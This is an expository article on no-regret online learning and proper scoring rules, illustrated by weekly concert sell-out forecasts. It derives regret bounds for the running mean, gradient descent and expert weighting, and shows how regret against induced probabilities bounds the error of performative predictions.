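# No-Regret Learning and What Sublinear Regret Implies About Prediction Error

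## Repeated forecasts, scores and forecasts that change outcomes

No-regret learning is the study of how to make a long run of decisions so that their total loss is close to that of some benchmark. It belongs to online learning, the part of machine learning in which data arrive one item at a time and the learner has to act before seeing the next. In *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the central idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed measuring an action by how far its utility falls short of the best action in the same state of the world. This shortfall is called regret, a name that seems to come from John Milnor and that Savage disliked as too emotional. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games, and forecasters use it in that repeated form.

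No-regret learning gives forecasters guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, even if the future does not resemble the past. These guarantees limit how far the forecaster falls behind a benchmark, but people who rely on the forecasts usually want to know how far the published probability is from the real one. Whether they can learn this from a regret guarantee depends on the benchmark. The question also gets harder when publishing a forecast changes the event.

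### One forecast a week

Suppose that every Friday for T weeks, a local newspaper prints the probability p_t that Saturday's concert in the town hall will sell out, where t is the week. On Saturday the concert either sells out (y_t = 1) or does not (y_t = 0), and on Sunday the editor scores the forecast. The forecaster knows all the earlier outcomes when choosing each new number. The protocol does not restrict how the outcomes arise. They may be coin flips, follow the seasons, or depend on what the newspaper printed.

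The editor needs a rule for scoring forecasts. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − y)². A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the concert sells out and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the same forecast receives a penalty of about 0.36 or 1.20. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If an event happens after a forecast of 0, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

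Both are losses here, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign and treat scores as rewards. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work has moved to losses. Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score also adds the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which simply doubles every score for a yes-or-no event.

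A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Let q be the true probability. The forecast p costs (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcome and does not depend on the forecast. The term (p − q)² is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so the honest forecast has a strictly better expected score than any other.

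We check this in the table below for a true probability of 0.7. The last column uses a linear rule, where the loss is 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome.

| Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The linear rule gives a forecaster who believes 0.7 an incentive to report 1.0, even though the rule looks reasonable. Gneiting and Raftery use it as an example of an improper score. They also discuss a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which checks only whether the outcome was the one the forecaster thought more likely. Under that rule, 0.51 and 0.99 do as well as an honest 0.7, so a good score is little evidence that the probability is accurate. A score can therefore measure accuracy only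 if inaccurate forecasts are expected to score worse.

### Regret and what "sublinear" means

A total loss is hard to interpret on its own. If every concert sells out with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, then even a forecaster who knows this loses 0.25 a week forever. Orabona builds up the definition of regret from this observation. Suppose an opponent draws numbers from a fixed distribution with variance σ² and a player tries to guess them, paying the squared error. A player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and expect to lose σ² per round, so a fair measure of anyone else's play is the loss in excess of σ²T. Orabona then drops the assumption about where the numbers come from and keeps the measure, with the best single guess in hindsight standing in for the mean:

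R(T) = Σ (p_t − y_t)² − min over p of Σ (p − y_t)².

*External regret* is a forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed forecast over the same rounds. With the Brier score, the best fixed forecast is the average of the outcomes.

Suppose the newspaper prints forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 over four weeks, and the concert sells out every week except the third. The losses are 0.25, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.16, which add up to 1.06. The best fixed forecast is 0.75, and its total loss is also 0.75. The regret is the difference, 0.31, or about 0.08 a week.

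Regret is *sublinear* if R(T)/T tends to zero or below as T grows. ("No regret" means the same thing, and it is a slightly misleading name, because the total may well go on rising forever.) What counts is the speed of the rise:

- If regret grows as T, the average is 1 after 100 rounds and still 1 after 10,000.
- If it grows as the square root of T, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.
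- If it grows as the natural logarithm of T, the average is about 0.046 after 100 rounds and 0.0009 after 10,000.

Real bounds multiply these by some constant, which can matter a good deal at T = 100 but hardly at all in the long run. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives the square root and the logarithm as the typical rates for gradient descent, a method that adjusts the forecast a little after each loss. The square root applies to convex losses in general, and the logarithm to strongly convex losses (those whose curvature never falls below some positive level), such as the Brier score.

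The value of a regret bound depends on how good the benchmark is, because a forecaster can have zero regret against the best fixed forecast and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose concerts alternate strictly between selling out and not selling out. Over any even number of weeks, a newspaper that prints 0.5 every week has the same loss as the best fixed forecast, so its regret is zero. A newspaper that spots the pattern and prints 1, 0, 1, 0 has no loss and a regret of −0.25T.

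### When the forecast changes the outcome

Classical work on scoring rules assumed that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption is doubtful for a forecast about a concert. Some readers who see a high number will hurry to buy tickets, and others will stay at home because they hate crowds.

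Economists had worried about this much earlier. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with enough reach must disturb the economy it describes, and that economic forecasting was therefore impossible with theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can come true even though it changes events. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 with *performative prediction*, a framework for models whose predictions influence the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something by being spoken.

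The forecasting version adds one object, the *response function* f, which takes the published forecast p and returns the probability of the event once p is public. In week t the newspaper prints p_t, and the concert then sells out with probability q_t = f(p_t), the *induced probability*. The notation comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which mostly reads f(p) as the forecaster's own belief after making the forecast, whereas here it is the actual probability. The function stays the same from week to week, so readers respond only to the current forecast. The forecaster does not know f and sees only the outcomes.

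A *fixed point* is a forecast that is accurate once published, so f(p) = p. The *prediction error* is the distance between the published forecast and the probability that results from it, |p_t − f(p_t)|, usually averaged over the rounds. This differs from the gap between forecast and outcome. If the newspaper prints 0.6 and the concert then sells out with probability 0.6, the prediction error is zero, although the outcome will differ from the forecast by 0.4 or 0.6. An observer can measure the gap to the outcome every Sunday but cannot measure the prediction error in any single week, because one concert is one draw from an unknown probability. It would therefore be useful to infer something about prediction error from regret, which can be bounded using the record of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that with no limit on the error, the true probability could be far above or below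 the printed one, and a reader could conclude nothing from the forecast.

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p in [0, 1]. This is the one-dimensional core of the argument by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. Continuity does not limit the number of fixed points, though. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these three forecasts would be accurate once printed. There is exactly one fixed point if, for some constant c < 1, changing the forecast by any amount changes f(p) by at most c times that amount.

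Two response functions will serve as standing examples. The *mild* one is

f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p.

Here a higher forecast leads to some extra ticket sales, which raise the probability of a sellout from 0.42 at p = 0 to 0.72 at p = 1. Solving p = 0.42 + 0.3p gives the single fixed point, 0.6. For any other forecast, the prediction error is 0.7 times the forecast's distance from 0.6. If the newspaper prints 0.9, the concert sells out with probability 0.69, and the error is 0.21.

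The *self-defeating* one has a jump:

f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p > 1/2.

The concert sells out exactly when the newspaper gives it no better than even odds. No fixed point exists, because no forecast matches the outcome it produces. The prediction error is always at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when the newspaper prints exactly 1/2. If the newspaper prints last week's outcome as this week's forecast, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) use this function as their standard difficult case in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* and credit it to Perdomo and colleagues.

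Boeken and colleagues arrive at the same function from a stylised epidemic, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases with probability above 1/2 makes the government order social distancing, which prevents those cases. They propose forecasting conditionally, with one probability for distancing and another for no distancing, since in their model the forecast affects cases only through the policy. Jumps also appear in real data. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite an empirical study that found a sudden change in actual graduation chances at that cutoff. The schools' response is milder than the all-or-nothing response in the epidemic model, but continuity is still a poor assumption wherever people act on a threshold, and without continuity an accurate public forecast is not guaranteed.

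### Four benchmarks

When forecasts influence outcomes, the question of how well an alternative forecast would have done has more than one meaning. Suppose that under the self-defeating response the newspaper prints 0.9 and the concert does not sell out. A forecast of 0 would have been perfect for that outcome. But if the newspaper had printed 0, the concert would have sold out and the loss would have been 1. The definition of a benchmark must therefore specify both its forecasts and the outcomes used to score them.

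A benchmark can also be too strict. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) describes dynamic regret, which compares each round's choice with the best choice for that round in hindsight. This is hopeless for probability forecasts, because the best forecast in hindsight is always 1 or 0, with zero loss. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson avoid this problem with a benchmark that varies from round to round but depends only on the induced probability, not on the outcome (the third of the four below).

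| Benchmark | Regret | What it compares with the forecaster's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast | External regret | The loss of the best single number, repeated every round, on the outcomes that occurred |
| Remapped forecast | Swap regret | The loss under the best rule that replaces each forecast value by another throughout, on the outcomes that occurred |
| Induced probability | Regret against the induced probability | The loss of reporting f(p_t) in every round, on the outcomes that occurred |
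| Counterfactual outcome | Performative regret | The loss of the best forecast, on the outcomes that forecast would itself have caused |

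## How an algorithm achieves sublinear external regret

A forecaster can achieve sublinear regret against the best fixed forecast without knowing how the outcomes arise. For the Brier score, forecasting the average of past outcomes is enough. Gradient descent works for other losses, and exponential weighting works for other benchmarks, such as the best of ten experts. The numerical examples mostly use T = 10,000 forecasts.

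### The running mean

In week t the newspaper prints the share of earlier concerts that sold out. The first forecast is arbitrary. From then on, each outcome pulls the forecast part of the way towards itself:

next forecast = p_t + (y_t − p_t)/t.

In online learning, forecasting the average of past outcomes is known as *follow the leader*, because that average is the fixed forecast with the best score so far.

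The regret bound has a short proof. Let B(t) be the total loss of the best fixed forecast over the first t weeks. Since p_t is the average of the first t − 1 outcomes, any other number p would have lost B(t − 1) + (t − 1)(p − p_t)² on them. When the outcome of week t arrives, the benchmark can adjust its number in hindsight, so B(t) is B(t − 1) plus the smallest possible value of

(t − 1)(p − p_t)² + (p − y_t)².

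Setting the derivative to zero gives p = p_t + (y_t − p_t)/t, which is the new running mean. At that point the expression equals (1 − 1/t)(y_t − p_t)². The benchmark's total therefore rises by (1 − 1/t)(y_t − p_t)² in week t, while the newspaper's total rises by the full (y_t − p_t)². The difference is the week's addition to regret, and summing over the weeks gives

R(T) = Σ (y_t − p_t)²/t ≤ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≤ 1 + ln T.

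At T = 10,000 the bound is 10.2, or about 0.001 a week.

We can check the formula on the four concerts from the earlier example, which sold out in every week but the third. Starting from 0.5, the running mean gives the forecasts 0.5, 1, 1 and 2/3. Its losses are 0.25, 0, 1 and 0.11, a total of 1.36 against 0.75 for the best fixed forecast. The regret is therefore 0.61, which matches the formula's 0.25/1 + 0/2 + 1/3 + 0.11/4. The miss in week 3 adds only a third of its loss to the regret, because it also raises the total loss of the best fixed forecast by the other two thirds.

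Orabona proves a looser bound, 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41. The proof starts from a lemma of Hannan's about a player who could use each week's leader one week early, with that week's outcome already included in the average. Such a player would lose no more in total than the best fixed forecast. A real forecaster is one week behind, so the regret is at most the extra loss caused by the delay. The average of t outcomes can move by only about 1/t when one more arrives, so the extra loss each week is small and the total grows only logarithmically. This proof works for more losses because it requires only that the leader move slowly.

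### Online gradient descent

The running mean relies on a formula for the best forecast so far. Online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced in 2003, needs only the slope of the latest loss. If g_t is the slope of week t's loss at the printed forecast, the update is

next forecast = p_t − η_t g_t,

where η_t is the step size. If the result falls outside [0, 1], the forecaster moves it back to the nearest end. For the Brier score the slope is 2(p_t − y_t), so the forecast again moves towards the outcome.

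The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) tracks the squared distance between the forecast and the best fixed forecast, u. Convexity means that a loss curve never dips below its tangent, so the week's regret against u is at most g_t(p_t − u). Expanding the square in the update then gives

g_t(p_t − u) ≤ [(p_t − u)² − (next forecast − u)²]/(2η_t) + η_t g_t²/2.

If the newspaper loses much more than u in some week, then either the step was large or the forecast moved closer to u. It cannot keep moving closer forever, because the distance starts out finite. Let G be the steepest slope the loss can have and D the width of the range of forecasts. With steps of D/(G√t), the distance terms add up to at most GD√T/2 and the step terms to at most GD√T. Together they give

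R(T) ≤ (3/2)GD√T.

For the Brier score on [0, 1], G = 2 and D = 1, so the bound at T = 10,000 is 300, or an average of 0.03 a week. The bound is useless for short records. At T = 100 it is 30, but a newspaper that printed 0.5 every week would lose exactly 25 in total, so its regret could not exceed 25.

The gap between 300 and 10.2 comes almost entirely from the step size. The general proof treats the loss as a straight line, but the Brier loss at u lies above its tangent by exactly (p_t − u)², so we can subtract that amount from the linear bound on each week's regret. With the smaller steps 1/(2t), the subtraction cancels the distance terms and leaves only a sum of terms proportional to 1/t. The same textbook gives the bound (G²/2α)(1 + ln T) for any loss whose second derivative is at least α. For the Brier score α = 2, so the bound is again 1 + ln T. The algorithm is also the same, since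 a step of 1/(2t) times a slope of 2(p_t − y_t) gives the running-mean update.

### Why flat losses cost √T

No algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret for every bounded convex loss. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* shows that any algorithm can incur regret of order GD√T, even when the losses come from a fixed random source. Predicting coin flips under the linear rule, the improper score from the earlier table, shows why.

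Suppose a fair coin decides whether each concert sells out. Under the linear rule the loss is |p − y|, so every forecast has an expected loss of 1/2, and every algorithm has an expected total loss of 5,000 over 10,000 weeks. The more common outcome leads by about 80 on average, so a benchmark that assigns it probability 1 every week loses only about 4,960. The expected regret is therefore about 40 for any algorithm, and it grows as √T because the lead does. Gradient descent comes within a small factor of this limit, since its bound here, with G = 1 and D = 1, is 150.

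Under the Brier score, hindsight about the same coin reduces the loss very little. The share of sellouts typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.005. Forecasting that share instead of 0.5 lowers the average weekly loss by the square of the difference, or about 0.25 in total over the whole record, and the expected total reduction is the same for every T. Regret grows logarithmically because the algorithm has to learn the probability. After t weeks the running mean is typically off by about 1/(2√t), which adds about 1/(4t) to the expected loss, and these additions sum to roughly (ln T)/4. A running mean that starts at 0.5 has an expected regret of about 2.7 after 10,000 flips. Orabona notes that logarithmic regret is unavoidable for squared loss.

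Curvature also keeps the leader, the best fixed forecast so far, from jumping. Under the linear rule the leader is always 0 or 1 (except in a tie), and when the past outcomes are nearly balanced, a single concert can move it from one to the other.

### Weighting experts

Now suppose the newspaper consults ten experts, each of whom gives a probability every week, and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. Its regret is still external regret, but is now measured against the best single expert instead of the best fixed number.

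Every expert starts with weight 1. After each outcome, the newspaper multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, so an expert with total loss L has weight e^(−ηL). The newspaper makes its own forecast by blending the experts' forecasts, favouring experts with more weight.

The proof follows the sum of the weights. Let W be the sum before week t and W′ the sum after it, and define the week's *allowance* as −(1/η) ln(W′/W). The allowance is large when the trusted experts did badly. Over the whole record the allowances telescope. The sum starts at N, the number of experts, and ends no lower than the best expert's own weight, so the allowances add up to at most

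best expert's total loss + (ln N)/η.

A newspaper that never loses more than its allowance therefore has regret of at most (ln N)/η, no matter how long the record is. A higher learning rate η lowers this bound but makes the allowance harder to stay within.

For a general convex loss between 0 and 1, the newspaper prints the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, its loss can exceed the allowance by at most η/8 a week, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Choosing η to minimize this bound gives √(T ln N / 2). For ten experts and 10,000 weeks, the best η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107.

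Under the Brier score, the weighted average always stays within the allowance if η is at most 1/2, because e^(−η × loss) is then a concave function of the forecast. Losses with this property are called *exp-concave*. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) credits the general result to Kivinen and Warmuth. For the Brier score with η = 1/2, regret is at most 2 ln N, which is about 4.6 for ten experts.

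Vladimir Vovk's *aggregating algorithm* does better by replacing the average with a different blend. Before printing anything, the newspaper works out both possible allowances, a₁ in case the concert sells out and a₀ in case it does not. It then looks for a forecast that stays within both. A loss is *mixable* at rate η, in the definition given by *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014), if such a forecast exists for every set of experts and weights. The Brier score is mixable up to η = 2, and the forecast

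p = 1/2 + (a₀ − a₁)/2

does the job.

Suppose one expert always says 0 and another always says 1. In the first week their weights are equal, both allowances are 0.283, and the newspaper prints 0.5, which loses 0.25 either way. If the concert sells out, the second expert then holds 88% of the weight, so the weighted average is 0.88. Printing 0.88 would lose 0.776 if the next concert did not sell out, which exceeds the allowance of 0.717. The aggregating algorithm instead gives 0.83, which would lose 0.691.

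With η = 2, the regret is at most (ln N)/2, or 1.15 for ten experts, regardless of T. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. (They state the bound as ln N because their version of the Brier score is twice as large.) *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) cites Vovk's proof that only mixable losses allow constant regret.

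Vovk and Zhdanov also tested the algorithm on probabilities converted from bookmakers' odds, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. The algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though some bookmakers did poorly, and the theoretical limit was rather tight in the tennis data. This is impressive because the algorithm uses no information about tennis except the odds, but it relies on at least one bookmaker being informed about the sport.

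The experts can be fixed forecasts instead of people. If the newspaper runs the aggregating algorithm on 101 fixed forecasts, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, its regret against the best of them is at most 2.31. The best fixed forecast between 0 and 1 lies within 0.005 of one of these, which adds at most 0.25 to the bound over 10,000 weeks. The total bound, 2.56, is well below the running mean's bound of 10.2, but the newspaper has to maintain 101 weights instead of one average.

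### When outcomes react to the forecast

All of these bounds hold even if someone chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast. In the running-mean proof, p_t is fixed before y_t arrives, and week t adds at most 1/t to the regret whichever outcome occurs. The gradient inequality holds for each loss separately, and the aggregating algorithm accounts for both outcomes before issuing its forecast. None of the proofs averages over possible outcomes, so none depends on a probability distribution that the public could change by reacting to the forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes this kind of forecasting as a way of correcting past errors, and it also allows outcomes to depend on the forecast.

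Sublinear regret here depends on the newspaper being able to print intermediate numbers. Suppose it could print only "will sell out" or "will not sell out", and the public always did the opposite. Any deterministic rule would be wrong in all T weeks. One of the two fixed answers would be wrong in at most T/2 of them, so the regret would be at least T/2. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* uses this argument to motivate random choices, which restore a guarantee for the expected number of mistakes, but only if the outcome cannot depend on the answer drawn. Randomization would not help the newspaper, because readers react to the printed answer.

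With probabilities, a contrary public can still make the newspaper's score bad, but in doing so it also spoils the benchmark's score. The self-defeating response function is the extreme case: the concert sells out exactly when the printed forecast is at most 1/2. Starting from a forecast of 0, the running mean produces this record:

| Week | Forecast | Outcome | Loss | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
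| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.74 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.80 |

This pattern continues indefinitely. After an even number of weeks, half the concerts have sold out, so the newspaper prints 1/2 and the next concert sells out. That raises the average slightly above 1/2, and the following concert does not sell out. From week 2 on, the forecast is 1/2 in odd weeks and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even weeks. Farina and Perdomo discuss the same run, but in their printed formula the forecast falls below 1/2 in odd weeks, which does not match the sequence the update produces.

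The best fixed forecast over any even number of weeks is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25 a week. The newspaper's regret against it is 2.53 after 100 weeks, 3.10 after 1,000 and 3.68 after 10,000. Regret grows logarithmically, rising by about 0.58, or (ln 10)/4, each time the number of weeks increases tenfold. After 10,000 weeks the average regret is below 0.0004 a week, but every forecast was at least 1/2 away from the probability it induced.

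## From regret to prediction error

The running mean's external regret stays small under the self-defeating response because the benchmark, a single fixed number, is just as inaccurate as the forecasts. Regret against a benchmark that predicts the induced probability f(p_t) every week measures prediction error directly. External regret can measure it only if some fixed forecast would have been nearly accurate throughout.

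### What an inaccurate forecast costs

Suppose the newspaper prints p and the concert then sells out with probability q = f(p). The newspaper's expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as in the earlier calculation. A competitor who reports q for the same concert expects to lose only q(1 − q). The expected regret for the week is the difference,

(p − q)²,

which is the square of the prediction error. Under the mild response, for example, a forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.21, so its expected regret is 0.0441.

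Other proper scoring rules give a different function of p and q, and a picture helps to show which. Let H(q) be the expected loss of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q. For the Brier score this is q(1 − q), an arch that peaks at q = 1/2. Now fix a forecast p and let q vary. The expected loss is a weighted average of two numbers (the loss if the concert sells out and the loss if it does not), so its graph is a straight line. If the rule is proper, this line touches the arch at q = p and never passes below it. The expected regret is the height of the line above the arch at the true q. Mathematicians call this height a *Bregman divergence*. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

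q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The more sharply the arch bends, the faster the line rises away from it. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, calls a rule λ-strongly proper if the expected regret is always at least (λ/2)(p − q)², and shows that this is equivalent to a condition on the curvature of H. If H has a second derivative, that derivative must be at most −λ everywhere. For the Brier score it is −2, so λ = 2. For the logarithmic score it is −1/(q(1 − q)), which equals −4 at q = 1/2 and is lower everywhere else, so λ = 4. The expected logarithmic regret is therefore at least 2(p − q)², a case of Pinsker's inequality. For example, a forecast of 0.9 that induces a probability of 0.69 has an expected logarithmic regret of 0.167, well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.088.

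None of this works for the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is always 0.7, a newspaper that prints 1.0 every week has a regret of about −0.12 a week against the induced probability, even though its forecast is off by 0.3 every time.

Properness alone is not enough either, because under a rule that counts only wrong guesses, a predictor can have no regret even when its probabilities are wrong. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the true probability of a one is 1/3 and the predictor's estimate is 1/4. Zero is the better guess under both probabilities, so the predictor always guesses zero and never has any regret, although its estimate is always off by 1/12.

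Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that for a proper rule, vanishing expected regret forces the error to vanish if and only if the rule is strictly proper. They also show that for a broad class of strictly proper rules, no bound on the error can shrink faster than the square root of the regret. The Brier score illustrates why. Its expected loss is lowest at the true probability and almost flat nearby, so a small error adds very little to the loss.

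Some strictly proper rules give much weaker guarantees than the square-root bound. One example is the rule with H(q) = 1/16 − (q − 1/2)⁴, where H has zero curvature at q = 1/2. By our own calculation, an error of e can raise the expected loss under this rule by as little as e⁴/3. An average regret of 0.001 would guarantee only an average error below about 0.23, compared with 0.032 for the Brier score.

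### Average error and the number of bad forecasts

Let R be the newspaper's expected regret against the induced probability after T weeks. Under the Brier score, R is also the expected total of the squared errors. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so

average absolute error ≤ √(R/T).

Agarwal uses the same step to bound the errors of a system that ranks items by their estimated probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, the total squared error is at most R/2, so the bound becomes √(R/(2T)).

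The total also limits how many forecasts can be badly wrong. Under the Brier score, each forecast with an error of ε or more adds at least ε² to the total, so at most R/ε² forecasts can have such an error. As a share of all T forecasts, this is R/(ε²T), and half that under the logarithmic score. (Strictly, these are limits on the expected average error and the expected share, since R is an expectation.)

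| Average regret, R/T | Average error, Brier | Average error, logarithmic | Share of forecasts off by 0.2 or more, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at most 0.10 | at most 0.071 | at most 25% |
| 0.001 | at most 0.032 | at most 0.022 | at most 2.5% |
| 0.0001 | at most 0.010 | at most 0.007 | at most 0.25% |

Because the error bound is proportional to the square root of average regret, the newspaper has to reduce its average regret by a factor of 100 to guarantee one more decimal place of accuracy.

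These bounds are useful only if the newspaper has an upper limit on R. Algorithms for external regret provide one in the simple case where readers ignore the forecasts and every concert sells out with the same probability q. The induced probability is then q every week, so the benchmark that reports it is a fixed forecast. The best fixed forecast in hindsight has a total loss no higher than that of always forecasting q, so regret against q cannot exceed external regret.

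For T = 10,000, the running mean has external regret of at most 10.2, so its average error is at most √(10.2/10,000) = 0.032. The general regret bound for gradient descent is 300, so the same formula bounds its average error at 0.173. An error of 0.03 would hardly change anyone's plans, but an error of 0.173 is enough to turn a true probability of 0.33 into a forecast of 0.5.

Both figures are worst-case guarantees. If q is 1/2 and the running mean starts at 0.5, we calculate an expected total squared error of about 2.4 and an average absolute error of about 0.008. The guarantee of 0.032 is four times that average error. One factor of two arises because 10.2 overstates the regret. The other arises because averaging squares gives extra weight to the early forecasts, which have the largest errors.

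### The equivalence theorem

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general link between regret and error for forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. In their model, the forecaster competes with experts who know the printed forecast, and therefore f(p_t), but not the outcome. If the scoring rule is proper, no such expert can expect to score better than one who reports f(p_t). The experts' forecasts do not affect the outcomes, so the experts are scored on the outcomes that the printed forecasts caused. As Treutlein and Hudson point out, a forecaster can therefore achieve sublinear regret just by being accurate, without seeking the forecast that would lead to the most favourable outcomes.

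The theorem states that, with probability 1, regret against the induced probability is sublinear if and only if the average prediction error tends to zero. It makes three assumptions:

- The scoring rule is strictly proper.
- The variance of the weekly scores, both the forecaster's and the benchmark's, stays below some fixed limit.
- All the forecasts lie in a closed set on which f is continuous, and on which the expected scores of p and of f(p) also vary continuously with p.

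The Brier score satisfies the variance condition because it lies between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score can violate it, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that keeping the forecasts at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 is enough to prevent this.

The proof begins by replacing actual scores with expected ones. Each week's actual regret differs from its expected value by luck. The expected luck is zero whatever happened in earlier weeks, so the luck in one week is uncorrelated with the luck in any other. The variance of the luck also never exceeds a fixed bound. The average luck therefore tends to zero with probability 1, by a version of the strong law of large numbers. So in the long run, average regret is small exactly when the average divergence between forecast and induced probability is small.

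The last step uses continuity to connect divergence with error. For any positive error ε, such as 0.05, the permitted forecasts whose error is at least ε form a closed and bounded (*compact*) set. The divergence is continuous on this set, so it has a minimum there, δ, which is positive because strict properness makes the divergence positive at every forecast in the set. Every forecast with an error of ε or more therefore adds at least δ to the expected regret. If average regret tends to zero, the share of such forecasts must tend to zero, and all the others have errors below ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the average error tends to zero. The converse follows in the same way with divergence and error exchanged.

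Bounded expected scores do not guarantee that average regret converges to a limit, although Oesterheld and colleagues also claim that they do. Suppose readers ignore the forecasts, and the newspaper alternates between accurate forecasts and forecasts that are off by 0.3, in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 weeks and so on. Its average squared error would keep swinging between about 0.008 and 0.082. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which requires only that the difference between average regret and average divergence converge to zero.

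The theorem does not require the forecasts to converge. In the bank-run example, a newspaper could switch its forecast between the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 forever without any error. If the forecasts do converge, Treutlein and Hudson show that under the same assumptions the limit is a fixed point exactly when regret is sublinear. This does not establish that a forecaster who does not know f can achieve sublinear regret, and under the self-defeating response no forecaster can.

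The explicit bounds for the Brier and logarithmic scores show how quickly the forecasts become accurate, because they give a minimum value for δ, which is ε² for the Brier score and 2ε² for the logarithmic score. The compactness argument shows only that δ is positive, so it can't be used to work out how accurate the forecasts are after 10,000 weeks.

The explicit bounds also make continuity unnecessary for the Brier score. Every error lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the error. The average squared error is therefore at most the average error, which is at most the square root of the average squared error. If either average tends to zero, so does the other, even if f has jumps. This matters for cases like the Wisconsin schools, where the response changes suddenly at a cutoff.

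With the logarithmic score, low average divergence still guarantees low average error, by Pinsker's inequality. The converse can fail without further conditions on f. For example, a newspaper that prints a probability of 0 for an event with probability 0.001 has an error of only 0.001 but an infinite expected regret.

### Luck in the scores

The bounds so far use expected regret, while a real record has only one outcome per week. Write e_t for p_t − q_t, the signed error. Under the Brier score, the actual regret in week t is

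e_t² − 2e_t(y_t − q_t).

The last term is luck, and it can easily hide the error in any one week. When the newspaper prints 0.9 and induces a sellout probability of 0.69, its loss is 0.086 lower than the accurate benchmark's if the concert sells out and 0.334 higher if it doesn't. The expected regret is 0.044, but a reader who saw only a few concerts might conclude that 0.9 was the better forecast.

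A running total of luck is a *martingale*: its expected change is always zero given everything that has happened so far. Several inequalities limit how far a martingale can drift. The best known, Azuma–Hoeffding, uses only the largest possible step, which is 2 here. With a 1% chance of failure, it limits the total luck after 10,000 weeks to 607. Adding this to a regret of 10.2 gives a bound of 0.25 on the average error, which is barely useful. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) notes that, more generally, the gap between actual and expected regret can grow as √T in the worst case, and uses the curvature of the loss to control this gap.

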